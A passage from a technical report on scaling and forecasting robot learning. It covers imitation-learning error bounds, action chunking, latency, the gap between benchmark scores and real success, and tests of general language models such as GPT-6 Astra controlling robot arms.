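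With enough rounds, the extra cost grows as uTε instead of T²ε. Here ε is the policy's error in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small however long the task is. If the wrong action smashes a glass, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. In the 2020 analysis, too, consulting an expert during practice does no better than plain copying in the worst case.

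The practical evidence for corrections is somewhat less clear than the theory. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that experiments in which corrections beat plain copying usually did not isolate the effect of the training loss, so part of the benefit may not come from the corrections.

These bounds treat each action as right or wrong, but a robot arm's errors vary in size. If each step enlarged a deviation by 5 percent, an error of one millimetre would grow to 13 centimetres after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows mathematically that carrying out several predicted actions before predicting again can prevent this exponential growth. It also finds an easier substitute for interactive corrections, which is to add random noise to the expert's actions during recording so that the demonstrations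 include small deviations and the expert's recoveries from them.

Robot developers had already adopted action chunks for practical reasons. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a chunking method for delicate two-handed work, such as slotting in a battery, where policy errors compound over time. The usual explanation for its success is that a robot performing 1,000 actions in chunks of 50 makes only 20 decisions, so it has fewer chances to drift off course.

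That explanation now looks incomplete at best. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies to predict 20 actions at a time on 90 simulated tasks. They then ran the same policies without chunks, making a new prediction at every step from an observation several steps old and carrying out only the action meant for that step. The policies made no fewer decisions than an ordinary single-step policy, yet the robot did at least as well as with chunks.

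Part of the reason seems to be that the demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the cameras had shown ten steps earlier. Chunking also trains a policy to predict each action from many different past observations, and Lazzati and colleagues found that this works like combining several models' predictions. They matched chunking's performance, both in simulation and on real robots, by choosing the delay between observation and action at random at each step. Chunking does reduce compounding errors, but a forecaster can't estimate the benefit by dividing the number of steps by the chunk length.

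### The time limit on each decision

Producing actions in chunks also gives a large model more time to compute. A controller needs actions at a fixed rate. At 50 actions per second, a model that supplies one action at a time must produce each one within 20 milliseconds.

A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it reads. If it reads k tokens per decision on hardware that performs F operations per second, it meets the deadline only if

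N ≤ F/(2kf).

With illustrative values of 600 tokens and 10¹⁴ operations per second, the limit is about 1.7 billion parameters. If the robot carries out 25 actions from each chunk while the model computes the next chunk, the deadline becomes half a second and the limit rises to about 42 billion. Real limits are lower because the hardware also needs time to read the parameters from memory and receive the images.

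The drawback is that the robot acts on older images. The model takes up to half a second to compute a chunk and the robot takes another half-second to carry it out, so the last action may be based on an image that is a second old. The results with delayed policies suggest that this does little harm in many tabletop tasks, but it would matter more if objects moved unexpectedly, for example because somebody bumped the table.

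Developers can loosen the limit further by splitting the work between two models. A large model interprets the scene and the instruction once or twice a second, and a small network uses the large model's latest output to issue movement commands at the full rate. Only the small network has to meet the 20-millisecond deadline. But it must also respond to anything that happens between updates, such as a plate starting to slip, without new input from the large model, so more knowledge in the large model may not improve the fastest reactions.

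ScaleVLA, the policy that Yu and colleagues built on a 552-billion-parameter model, divides the work similarly. Its backbone runs once per chunk and stops before the layers that would generate text. A smaller action network then reuses the backbone's output in each of the four passes that turn noise into movements. In one set of tests, the robot carried out queued actions while the model prepared their replacements.

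Sparse models help because N in the formula counts only the parameters in use. ScaleVLA's backbone has 276 times as many parameters as the smallest one in the comparison, but the policy takes less than twice as long per chunk. All those parameters must still fit in memory, and ScaleVLA ran on four data-centre processors, while the smaller policies needed one. For many tasks, meeting the latency limit is therefore coming to depend more on the hardware budget than on model size.

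### Lower error and real success

Some evidence suggests that prediction error is a good guide to task performance when only scale changes. Waymo's driving models had fewer failures in simulation as their loss fell, and RoboJEPA's planning improved along with its predictions once its training matched how it was used.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) found a much weaker link between prediction error and task success on a cheap robot arm. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of picking a green ball from among red ones and dropping it in a basket. He then compared their action error on 25 other demonstrations with their success in 930 trials on the real arm.

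For each kind of policy, more demonstrations brought lower error and more successes, but error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Across different kinds of policy, lower error was associated with worse performance. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. Part of this reversal comes from the scoring, because Cowling measured error over 24 future actions for that policy and over 50 or 100 for the others, and errors grow as predictions reach further into the future.

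The larger cause was that the arm often didn't move at all. The demonstrations began with a pause, and the policy with the lowest error, Diffusion Policy, stayed in its starting pose in 96 percent of trials. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the operator always starts moving. When Cowling cut the pause from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, although the error scores did not predict the improvement.

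The same failure explains why two policies with almost identical action errors had different success rates. After 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of trials and π0.5 in 73 percent. Counting only the trials in which the arm moved, they succeeded in 71 and 73 percent. Among those trials, SmolVLA's action error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Action error is therefore useful, but it can miss an entire kind of failure, in this case the arm not moving.

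Even with the same training data, prediction error was less closely linked to task performance than *Small-Scale Experiments* describes for language models. Four copies of SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations from different random starting points, had prediction errors within about 1 percent of each other, but they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten trials. With only ten trials per copy, some of that spread is due to chance, but across all the amounts of training data, the copies differed by more than chance would explain.

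The loss used to train a model can rise without its actions becoming less accurate. SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy learn by removing noise added to demonstrations. As training continued, their loss on held-out demonstrations rose two- to fivefold, while the error of their final actions stayed level or fell by as much as 29 percent. A team that stopped training when the loss began to rise could have ended up with a worse policy.

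Measuring error differently may make it a somewhat better guide to task success. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) counts squared error only during the short stretches that decide the outcome, such as lining up a gripper with the mouth of a bottle. This measure tracked success more closely than ordinary squared error did, in simulation and on four real tasks. But it still relies on recorded demonstrations, and the paper does not suggest that it can replace trials on a robot.

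Cowling's study covers one short task and small amounts of data, so it provides little evidence about the effect of pretraining on 20,000 hours. It does explain why a law fitted to action error may not hold for a new architecture, even on the same task.

### High scores on a familiar benchmark

Measuring success directly does not solve the problem if the test is too close to the training data. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, tests policies on the same tasks, objects and scenes they trained on, with only slight changes to the objects' starting positions.

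*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings in the LIBERO benchmark. Policies that had scored above 90 percent on the standard version fell to as low as zero. When the team replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, a policy told to fetch the dressing picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the policy grasped at the empty space. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was a string of random letters. The policy seems to have memorised movements rather than understood the task, and a standard LIBERO score doesn't show the difference.

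*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) separates the changes by type, and *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds results for newer policies. The table gives success rates for three policies, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, that were trained only on the standard version.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | LaST₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 1% | 56% | 80% |
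| Robot's starting pose | 4% | 32% | 36% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23% | 80% | 82% |
| Lighting | 8% | 89% | 87% |
| Background | 35% | 93% | 89% |
| Image noise | 15% | 76% | 78% |
| Layout of objects | 29% | 74% | 69% |
| All changes | 16% | 70% | 73% |

Policies now handle changes in what the cameras see much better. The 2026 paper's method raises the success rate with a moved camera from 80 to 88 percent, but adds only 0.3 percentage points when the robot starts in a different pose. This weakness with unfamiliar poses probably matters outside the benchmark too, because a policy's own mistakes leave the arm in poses the policy was not trained on.

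The standard LIBERO score is a poor measure of robustness, even for larger models. When Yu and colleagues replaced a 2-billion-parameter backbone with a 32-billion-parameter one from the same family, success on the standard tasks rose from 91.2 to 93.6 percent, but success on tasks with altered objects and surroundings fell from 29.3 to 22.8 percent. A much larger backbone did help ScaleVLA, but its success rate still fell by more than half, from 96.1 percent on the standard tasks to 45.1 percent on the altered ones.

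These failures are not evidence that scaling can't produce robust robots. LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations per task in nearly fixed scenes, the kind of repetitive data that Lin and colleagues found of little use in new places. Xiaomi's policies, which had far more varied training, kept improving in rooms they had not seen.

### How reliable a paid robot must be

The reliability a customer needs depends on how much a failure costs. If a successful job earns v and a failed one costs c, the robot breaks even when its success rate p satisfies pv = (1 − p)c, or p = c/(c + v). To break even, the robot must succeed 91 percent of the time if a failure costs ten times what a job earns, and 99.9 percent of the time if it costs a thousand times as much. Ambi's sorting machines can therefore earn money while dropping a few packages an hour, but a robot that carries hot oil could not earn money if it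 dropped its load that often.

The cost of human help matters too. Suppose a robot attempts one job a minute and a worker needs three minutes to clear up each failure. At 90 percent success, the robot fails 48 times in an eight-hour shift and needs 144 minutes of help, so one worker can look after about three robots. At 99 percent, the average that Generalist reports for GEN-1, the same worker can look after about 30. The last few percentage points can therefore change the economics far more than the first fifty, although they look small on a chart of average success.

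Low failure rates also take many trials to verify. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 jobs takes about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, more than three times as many trials as in Cowling's whole study. LIBERO-PRO uses 50 trials per task. A perfect score on those is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 percent, or about one failure every 17 minutes at one job a minute.

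## General-purpose models controlling robots

Almost every robot described so far ran on a policy trained with demonstrations, recorded actions or practice. In September 2026, several teams connected robots, without such training, to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had just released for coding, office work and research. On some benchmarks, it beat policies built for robots. If a general-purpose model can control a robot without special training, the shortage of robot recordings matters less than it seemed to, and the scaling curve for language models may be the most relevant one.

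### Three ways to use a general model

In direct control, the general model chooses every movement. It receives the camera images, the joint readings and the instruction, and outputs the gripper's target position, its angle and how far it should open. Conventional software calculates the joint angles needed to put the gripper there, the arm moves, and the model receives new images. No network trained for the task on robot data sits between the model and the motors.

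The model can also write a program that moves the robot and checks the cameras as it runs. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) at Huawei had Astra press a lift button this way. It succeeded in all 30 simulated trials from a fixed starting point, but it took 17 minutes on average when it knew little more than the names and limits of the robot's joints. It took about 7 minutes with an exact description of the robot's shape and cameras, and about 5 with a full record of one earlier success. In some trials, Astra wrote its own short routine to move the arm slightly and then check whether the button had lit up. The researchers turned this into a reusable tool, which cut the time for the final approach by about 30 percent.

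In supervision, a learned policy proposes a series of movements, such as the next 50 actions. The general model looks at the proposal and the scene, then either lets the robot carry out the first few actions or substitutes a short correction.

Developers can also use a general model as a frozen backbone, which means they leave its parameters unchanged and train a small action network that takes the model's internal representation of the scene as input. The robot can act quickly because the general model doesn't produce text, but the developers still need demonstrations of each task.

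### Galbot's tests of Astra

The robotics company Galbot ran the broadest set of tests, which it describes in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). All results below come from simulation, and the learned policy is π0.5.

| Tasks | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Astra supervising π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm, mostly simple pick-and-place | 98% | 36% | 92% |
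| Two arms, ten harder tasks | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Dexterous hands, score out of 100 | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |
| Kitchen, single skills π0.5 had trained on | 28% | 52% | 52% |
| Kitchen, combinations π0.5 had trained on | 16% | 12% | 28% |
| Kitchen, new combinations | 56% | 4% | 36% |

Each of the first three rows covers ten tasks with five trials per task, and each kitchen row covers 25 trials. The pick-and-place benchmark supplies no training data, so neither π0.5 nor Astra was trained on those tasks. π0.5 was trained specifically for the two-armed tasks, but its 16 percent comes from published results instead of matched trials. Galbot also chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 was known to do badly, so the gap between 16 and 48 percent probably overstates how much Astra would improve on π0.5 across the whole benchmark.

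Supervision worked best where the policy, π0.5, could already perform the movements. On the two-armed tasks, π0.5 generated 86 percent of the steps the robot carried out, and Astra's corrections made up the rest. Together they scored 100 on folding clothes, compared with 40 for Astra alone. But π0.5's proposals could also lower the score. On sorting objects by category, Astra scored 100 alone and 71 with π0.5.

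The row for new kitchen combinations is the most relevant to whether robots can cope outside their training data. Astra completed 14 of 25 and π0.5 completed one, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Adding the policy reduced Astra's count to nine, though chance could explain that drop. The model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* also succeeded much less often when familiar skills came in unfamiliar combinations. A general model may handle this kind of novelty better because working out which drawer to open first is closer to reasoning than to movement.

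Astra struggled when it controlled a dexterous hand directly, often closing all the fingers at once and pushing the object away. Galbot also ran tests in which the object started in the hand and the controller had to keep it turning at a set speed. With a cylinder, a controller trained by reinforcement learning stayed on target for 77 percent of steps, while Astra did so for 0.5 percent. With a rectangular block, neither controller dropped the object, but Astra turned it too slowly. To keep an object turning, some fingers have to let go and take a new hold while the others support it, but Astra mostly kept its existing grip.

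Astra performed worst at walking. For each half-second of motion, it had to write 1,625 consistent numbers describing the position and speed of a humanoid's whole body. It made five attempts at one obstacle course and kept notes between them. It fell on the first attempt, and on the next three it stayed upright but made almost no progress. On the fifth it covered 3.8 metres in 30 seconds and ended 6.5 metres short of the goal. A specialised motion generator reached the goal in 13 seconds.

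Those 30 seconds took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. The simulator paused during every call, but a real robot can't pause mid-step, so a model this slow can't directly control its walking, however good the model's outputs are.

Astra did far better when it only had to specify where to go. It followed 92 percent of a set of written routes through simulated buildings, compared with 72 percent for the best dedicated navigation system. On one dataset, it found the requested object in 82 percent of searches, compared with 66 percent for the best dedicated system, but it took long detours. With a pretrained controller handling balance and limb movement, it also beat the best of three published reinforcement learning methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks, although it received exact information about the simulated scene.

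The results therefore support a weaker version of the premise that controlling a body needs its own approach. Robots still seem to need a specialised controller to coordinate many joints quickly or to handle contact that changes from moment to moment, but they often don't need one to choose what to do or to make simple gripper movements.

### How much of the weakness is in the software

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested direct control on all 42 two-armed tasks in RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark from which Galbot drew its ten. Astra succeeded 22.5 percent of the time, with 50 trials per task. The best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard, DM0.5, reached 19.3 percent. Astra had the advantage of a written description of each task and how it is scored, which the other policies had not received.

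Astra and the public policies did well on different tasks, which the averages don't show. On seven tasks, Astra succeeded at least 20 percent of the time, while no public policy reached 5 percent. On one of these, pushing a T-shaped block into place, Astra succeeded in 60 percent of trials and the best policy in less than 1 percent. Eight other tasks showed the reverse. When building a tower, for example, Astra succeeded in 2 percent of trials and the best policy in 79 percent. In one attempt, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

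Zhang and colleagues found Astra especially weak on tasks that need precision, where it succeeded 4 percent of the time. Within weeks, another team showed that the software around the model caused much of this weakness, which had looked like a basic limit of a model trained mostly on text and pictures.

In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept the same Astra model and motion planner but changed the interface between them. In the original setup, Astra received images from only the last two steps, and it got no new images until the arm had finished each planned movement. In the new setup, it kept every image from the attempt, and each movement stopped after about 0.8 seconds. The team also added gripper readings, depth estimates calculated from the ordinary camera images, and a way for Astra to run code that converts a point in an image into a position in space. The final version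 also removed the limit of 100 decisions per attempt.

The table gives RoboDojo scores out of 100, which include credit for partly completed tasks.

| Type of task | Astra, original software | Astra, *JustRUA* software | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 33.4 | 47.3 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 12.7 | 29.1 | 24.8 |
| Long tasks | 21.5 | 52.2 | 33.7 |
| Memory | 43.0 | 70.8 | 47.7 |
| Open-ended instructions | 34.4 | 52.2 | 2.4 |

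The success rate nearly doubled, from 22.5 to 43.3 percent, without any training. The precision score rose from half of DM0.5's to slightly above it. Some of this improvement may be luck, because Wang and colleagues used a smaller set of 111 attempts and kept the changes that scored best on that same set. But the improvement is large and appears in all five types of task.

The model's training compute stayed the same while its measured ability rose by more than the difference between most neighbouring policies on the leaderboard. This complicates any scaling curve for general models on robots. A forecaster who plots Astra at 22 percent and its successor at 45 percent might credit the larger model with a gain that better software alone could have produced.

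Raising Astra's reasoning effort, which controls how much text it generates before acting, did not help in the same way. The overall score was 33.3 at low effort, 38.0 at medium and 37.4 at high. The better software was also expensive, at about $12.50 in model fees per attempt, because Astra has to reprocess the growing history of images before every decision.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 further trials for *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*. They reached 26.9 percent on RoboDojo with their own software and 76 percent on RoboTwin 2.0, another set of two-armed tasks. Astra succeeded in only 11 percent of the tasks they designed to be easy to understand but to require exact angles, or turning and moving at once. On real robots, it succeeded in 40 percent of trials without any demonstrations. It handled basic pick-and-place reliably but failed some tasks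 with tight constraints every time. Better software has therefore not removed the physical weakness, even if early tests exaggerated it.

Their experiment with touch is relevant to Rodney Brooks's claim that robots need a sense of touch. On five contact tasks, such as plugging in an HDMI cable, Astra succeeded in 14 percent of trials with cameras alone. Adding images from touch sensors raised this to 30 percent, and giving the measured forces as written numbers raised it to 50 percent. These results support Brooks's claim that touch is valuable, but not his view that a robot must learn from large amounts of touch data. Astra could use the numbers straight away, presumably because it can reason that a sudden rise in force means the plug has hit the edge of the socket.

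The teams got conflicting results on whether showing Astra a demonstration helps. Zhou and colleagues found that a full demonstration, with pictures, movements and a written explanation, raised success from 64 to 86 percent on five tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that a single demonstration slightly lowered success across 34 tasks. Because the second test was broader, it suggests that Astra may not reliably learn new tasks from demonstrations.

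### Playground's index

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark, so a 120-point lead means about twice the odds. The reference point is π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024 and the predecessor of π0.5.

The leading policy's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since the start of September 2026. By 23 November, general language models held the top two places. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, was first, with odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was second. Models built specifically for robots were still improving at the earlier five-month rate.

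The five-week figure is based on very few events. According to Playground's own chart, the leading models held odds near 20 to 1 for most of the autumn. Then Claude Fable 5.2 reached 50 to 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 104 to 1, eight days apart. This fivefold jump after a nearly flat stretch looks more like a step than steady exponential growth, but two releases are too few to tell which it is.

High odds of beating a model from 2024 are also a poor measure of absolute ability. On the hardest tasks in a benchmark that uses real robots, the top language model fully succeeded in only one attempt in ten. Including the failed attempts, each success took about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees, which works out to about three minutes and $12 per attempt. A worker paid $20 an hour would cost $10 for the same 30 minutes.

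Playground sells evaluations, so it benefits when developers believe that robot models are changing quickly. This is a reason to treat the headline growth rate with care, though the same page also reports a low completion rate and a high cost, which make the technology look less impressive.

The analysis compares robot ratings with coding skill. Astra and its rivals control robots partly by calculating and writing code, so models that code better might also control robots better. Across 21 language models, those that did better on 13 coding benchmarks usually had higher robot ratings. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is some of the best evidence that general progress carries over to robots, because the models come from several developers and most probably had no special preparation for the task.

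Three of the newest models rated higher on robot control than their coding scores predicted. Playground fitted a line to the 13 models released before October and compared later models with it. GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above the line, or about nine times the predicted odds. GPT-6.2 Sol, which had a result on only one robot benchmark, was 237 points above, or about four times the odds, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above, or about three times. The other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, were no further from the line than earlier models usually are.

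### ScaleVLA and the size of the backbone

When a general-purpose model controls a robot directly, the results depend on whatever the company has put into the model. Researchers can run a more controlled experiment by using the model as a frozen backbone, with its weights fixed, because they can attach the same action network to models of different sizes and train that network on the same demonstrations. Yu and colleagues did this for ScaleVLA with backbones of 2 to 552 billion parameters, the largest of which was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a sparse model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

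Their clearest result concerns the number of demonstrations. The table shows success rates on one group of simulated tabletop tasks, LIBERO-Goal.

| Demonstrations per task | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 61% | 61% | 77% |
| 10 | 55% | 70% | 83% | 88% |
| 25 | 85% | 83% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 86% | 89% | 95% | 95% |

On one group of tasks, the policy with the largest backbone did slightly better with 10 demonstrations than the policy with the smallest backbone did with 50, a four-fifths reduction in robot data. The reduction was smaller on a second group of tasks, which were longer. There, the largest backbone scored 75 percent with 10 demonstrations, the smallest scored 82 percent with 50, and the largest needed about half as many demonstrations as the smallest to do equally well.

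The team also tested three backbones on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one arm to the other and plug it in. The robot succeeded in 4 of 10 trials with the 2-billion-parameter backbone and 9 of 10 with the 552-billion-parameter one. All the failures happened when the robot tried to plug the charger in. If the two backbones were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 17, so the result is only suggestive.

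The third backbone, from π0.5, is also small but had already trained on a large amount of robot data, and it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. On this task, robot data helped a small backbone almost as much as a vast increase in size did. When the team moved the charger or the socket to unfamiliar positions, the three backbones succeeded in 5, 7 and 8 of 15 trials, which is too close to rank them.

In the charger test, the smallest and largest backbones had similar action errors on held-out demonstrations, although one succeeded about twice as often as the other. Cowling found the same problem on his cheap robot arm. ScaleVLA's median delay per action chunk was 216 milliseconds in simulation and 384 milliseconds on the real robot. The large policy still finished sooner than the others in its successful trials because it lined up the plug faster.

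These may not be effects of scale alone, because the 552-billion-parameter model also comes from a different family, with different training data and a newer design. It turns each observation into 568 tokens, while the smaller models use 212, so the action network receives a more detailed description of the scene. That detail might matter more than parameter count for inserting a plug.

The smaller models help to separate these explanations, and they give a mixed answer. The table gives their average success rates on LIBERO-PRO.

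| Backbone | Parameters | Success with altered objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 2 billion | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 29% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 8 billion | 31% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 32 billion | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 45% |

Increasing model size from 2 to 32 billion parameters brought no consistent gain, but switching to DeepSeek brought a large one. The same pattern appeared in simulated kitchens. With 100 demonstrations per task, every backbone from 2 to 32 billion parameters scored between 43 and 46 percent, while DeepSeek's scored 55 percent. A smooth scaling law would not predict scores that stay flat and then jump, but a difference between model families would easily explain them.

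The evidence that larger models need fewer demonstrations is stronger. The 2-, 8- and 32-billion-parameter models in the LIBERO-Goal table all belong to the Cosmos-Reason2 family and use the same number of tokens. With 10 demonstrations, their success rates rose with size from 55 to 70 to 83 percent. Even within one family, then, larger backbones seem to learn familiar tasks from less robot data, but it is much less clear that size alone makes a policy more robust.

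Several members of the ScaleVLA team also contributed to Galbot's evaluation of Astra, so the two studies are not independent. An outside group could repeat the backbone comparison with fairly little compute, since only the action network needs training. The most informative version would give all the backbones equally detailed images and include several models above 32 billion parameters from the same family.

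### Transfer or robot data?

Astra's results have two competing explanations. One is transfer, in which ordinary training on text, code, images and video teaches a model enough about space and objects to move a gripper. If so, robots will improve as general models do, with little need for recorded demonstrations. The other is that OpenAI added robot data to the training. In that case, Astra is partly a robot policy inside a much larger model, and further progress may still depend on how many useful recordings exist.

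Vedder writes that Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind pretrained to predict both egocentric and teleoperation data, and that this pretraining gave it the ability to control robots. He cites tests of what Astra can do but no source for how OpenAI trained it. Wang and colleagues assume the opposite, that models like Astra can control robots "without any robot-specific training", and also cite no source for this.

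OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes no claim about robots and lists no robot benchmark among its dozens of results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data only as "diverse datasets", which leaves open whether the model was trained on robot data.

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union. It lists text, images, audio and more than a million hours of video. It does not mention robot, egocentric or teleoperation data, and OpenAI left the box for other kinds of data empty. According to the summary, Astra outputs text, and the audiovisual material entered training through captions, transcripts and similar text. This makes it less likely that Astra learned by predicting what a head-worn camera would record next.

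But the disclosure doesn't rule out robot data. OpenAI also obtained private video from third parties that it doesn't describe, and its contractors created data for "a wide variety of tasks". Robot movements written out as numbers could count as text. Gizchina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret* claims that about 100 people collect teleoperation data for the company. Even if that is accurate, it would show only that OpenAI has such data, not that Astra trained on it. Vedder's claim is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted.

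Zhang and colleagues connected two other language models to the same robot with the same software. Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.9 percent for DeepSeek-Flash and 0.9 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. The 25-fold increase between the two OpenAI models is some indirect evidence that the improvement came from new training data.

The scoring could also be magnifying a smaller improvement. If a task takes ten correct decisions in a row, a 0.9 percent success rate means getting each one right about 62 percent of the time, and a 22.5 percent success rate means about 86 percent. That is still a large improvement. This explanation is incomplete, however, because the score that gives partial credit rose just as sharply, from 1.1 to 29.0.

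General training could have produced an improvement of that size. In the launch announcement, Astra scored 93 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find small items on a computer screen, while another predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 77. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the score rose from under 20 percent to almost 100, partly because of changed settings. Locating things precisely and learning from the results of one's actions both help in moving a gripper, and neither requires robot data.

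Astra's strengths and weaknesses support the same conclusion. It did best on new combinations of tasks and unusual instructions, and worst on finger control, pouring and stacking. Policies trained on teleoperation show roughly the reverse pattern. If Astra did learn from a lot of teleoperation data, it seems to have gained surprisingly little of the skill that such data normally produces.

The evidence of special training for robots is stronger for GPT-6.2 Astra, the November model. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average standing on coding benchmarks rose by 7 percentile points and the robot rating rose by 317 points. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, coding rose by 20 percentile points but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Playground found that differences on a general intelligence index couldn't explain the gap either, and it believes that laboratories have begun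 tuning their models for robots.

That check is weaker than it sounds, because the index Playground used evidently misses a good deal of spatial and interactive skill. The index rose only from 60.9 to 61.2 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while ScreenSpot-Pro and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose a lot. A model could therefore improve at those skills, and become a better robot controller with no robot data, without scoring higher on the index. Playground concedes that its public results "cannot yet pin down" the cause.

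The two explanations are also compatible. Transfer probably accounts for much of the broad rise across language models, since robot ratings closely followed coding skill, and some robot-specific training may account for the latest jump in the top ratings. Results from DeepSeek models hint at how the two could combine. A DeepSeek Flash model was almost useless when it controlled a robot directly, yet one from the same line, possibly a different version, made the best backbone in ScaleVLA once an action network had learned from a few demonstrations. A general model may therefore already represent much of what a robot needs to know about a scene, and a modest amount of robot data may be enough to make that knowledge usable.

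A developer with an open model could test this by training two copies that differ only in whether their training data includes egocentric and teleoperation data, then running both on the same robot with the same software. Language-model scaling curves would be a reasonable guide to what robots can do with a gripper if the copy trained without that data did nearly as well as the other, but not if it performed like GPT-5.5.

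## Forecasting when the curve may change

To predict a date from a scaling curve, a forecaster chooses an error low enough for the job, uses the curve to estimate how much compute would reach it, and then estimates when somebody will have that much compute. The second step assumes that the same curve continues, because its exponent was fitted to existing models and the target error is lower than any they have reached.

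### From an exponent to a date

Suppose the reducible error falls with training compute C as C^(−c). Cutting it by a factor of r then takes r^(1/c) times the compute. If compute grows g-fold a year, the wait in years is

t = ln r / (c · ln g)

Halving the exponent c doubles the wait. It also squares the compute multiple, since r^(2/c) is the square of r^(1/c).

The latest figure for g is 4.3, which Our World in Data published on 2 December 2026 from Epoch AI's records of the training compute of notable models since 2010. A slower rate is also worth trying, because training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips for long unless they use a rising share of it or last longer. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

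With the text exponent of 0.18, using a thousand times as much compute would cut the reducible loss to 29 percent of its present value. If the exponent were half as large, the same cut would take a million times as much compute. Times in the table are measured from December 2026.

| Growth in compute | 1,000 times the compute | 1,000,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold a year | 4.7 years (2031) | 9.5 years (2036) |
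| 2.5-fold a year | 7.5 years (2034) | 15.1 years (2042) |

The forecast date for the same target therefore varies by more than ten years between the most and least favourable cases. A late change of slope delays it less than an early one. If the exponent halves only after compute has grown 32-fold, halfway to 1,000-fold on a logarithmic scale, the wait at the faster growth rate is 7.1 years.

Some evidence suggests that 4.3 is now too high. The largest estimate in the Our World in Data chart is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. The largest in Epoch AI's 2025 list was 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 4, so the record less than doubled in 14 months. But about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, and the true record-holder may be among them.

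For robots that learn by imitation, hours of recordings may be a better basis for forecasts than FLOP. Generalist's collection grew from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to half a million in April 2026, a rate of 4.4-fold a year. If that rate continued, and if Xiaomi's exponent of 0.30 applied, failures in unfamiliar rooms would halve about every 19 months. In 2031 the collection would reach 800 million hours, the amount needed for a 1 percent failure rate on Xiaomi's trend. If Generalist instead kept adding the same number of hours each month, as it would with a fixed budget for wages, it would need another 1,400 years. Two totals from one company aren't enough to tell whether growth is exponential or linear.

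### Can anyone see a bend coming?

The broken neural scaling law, from the 2022 paper by Caballero and colleagues, is the most general formula for a curve that changes slope. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

In this formula, y is the error, x is the resource that grows, a is the floor and b sets the height of the curve. The break is at x = d, and f sets how gradual it is. Far below d, the bracket is very close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above d, the last factor becomes (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The curve becomes steeper after the break if c₁ is positive and shallower if it is negative. Each further break adds another bracketed factor with three more constants.

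Such a curve gives little warning of the break. In an invented example, the exponent is 0.30 before the break and 0.15 after it. The table shows how far the reducible error lies above the line a forecaster would have drawn through the early points.

| Compute, relative to the break | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.1% | Practically 0 |
| One tenth | 1.4% | 0.0004% |
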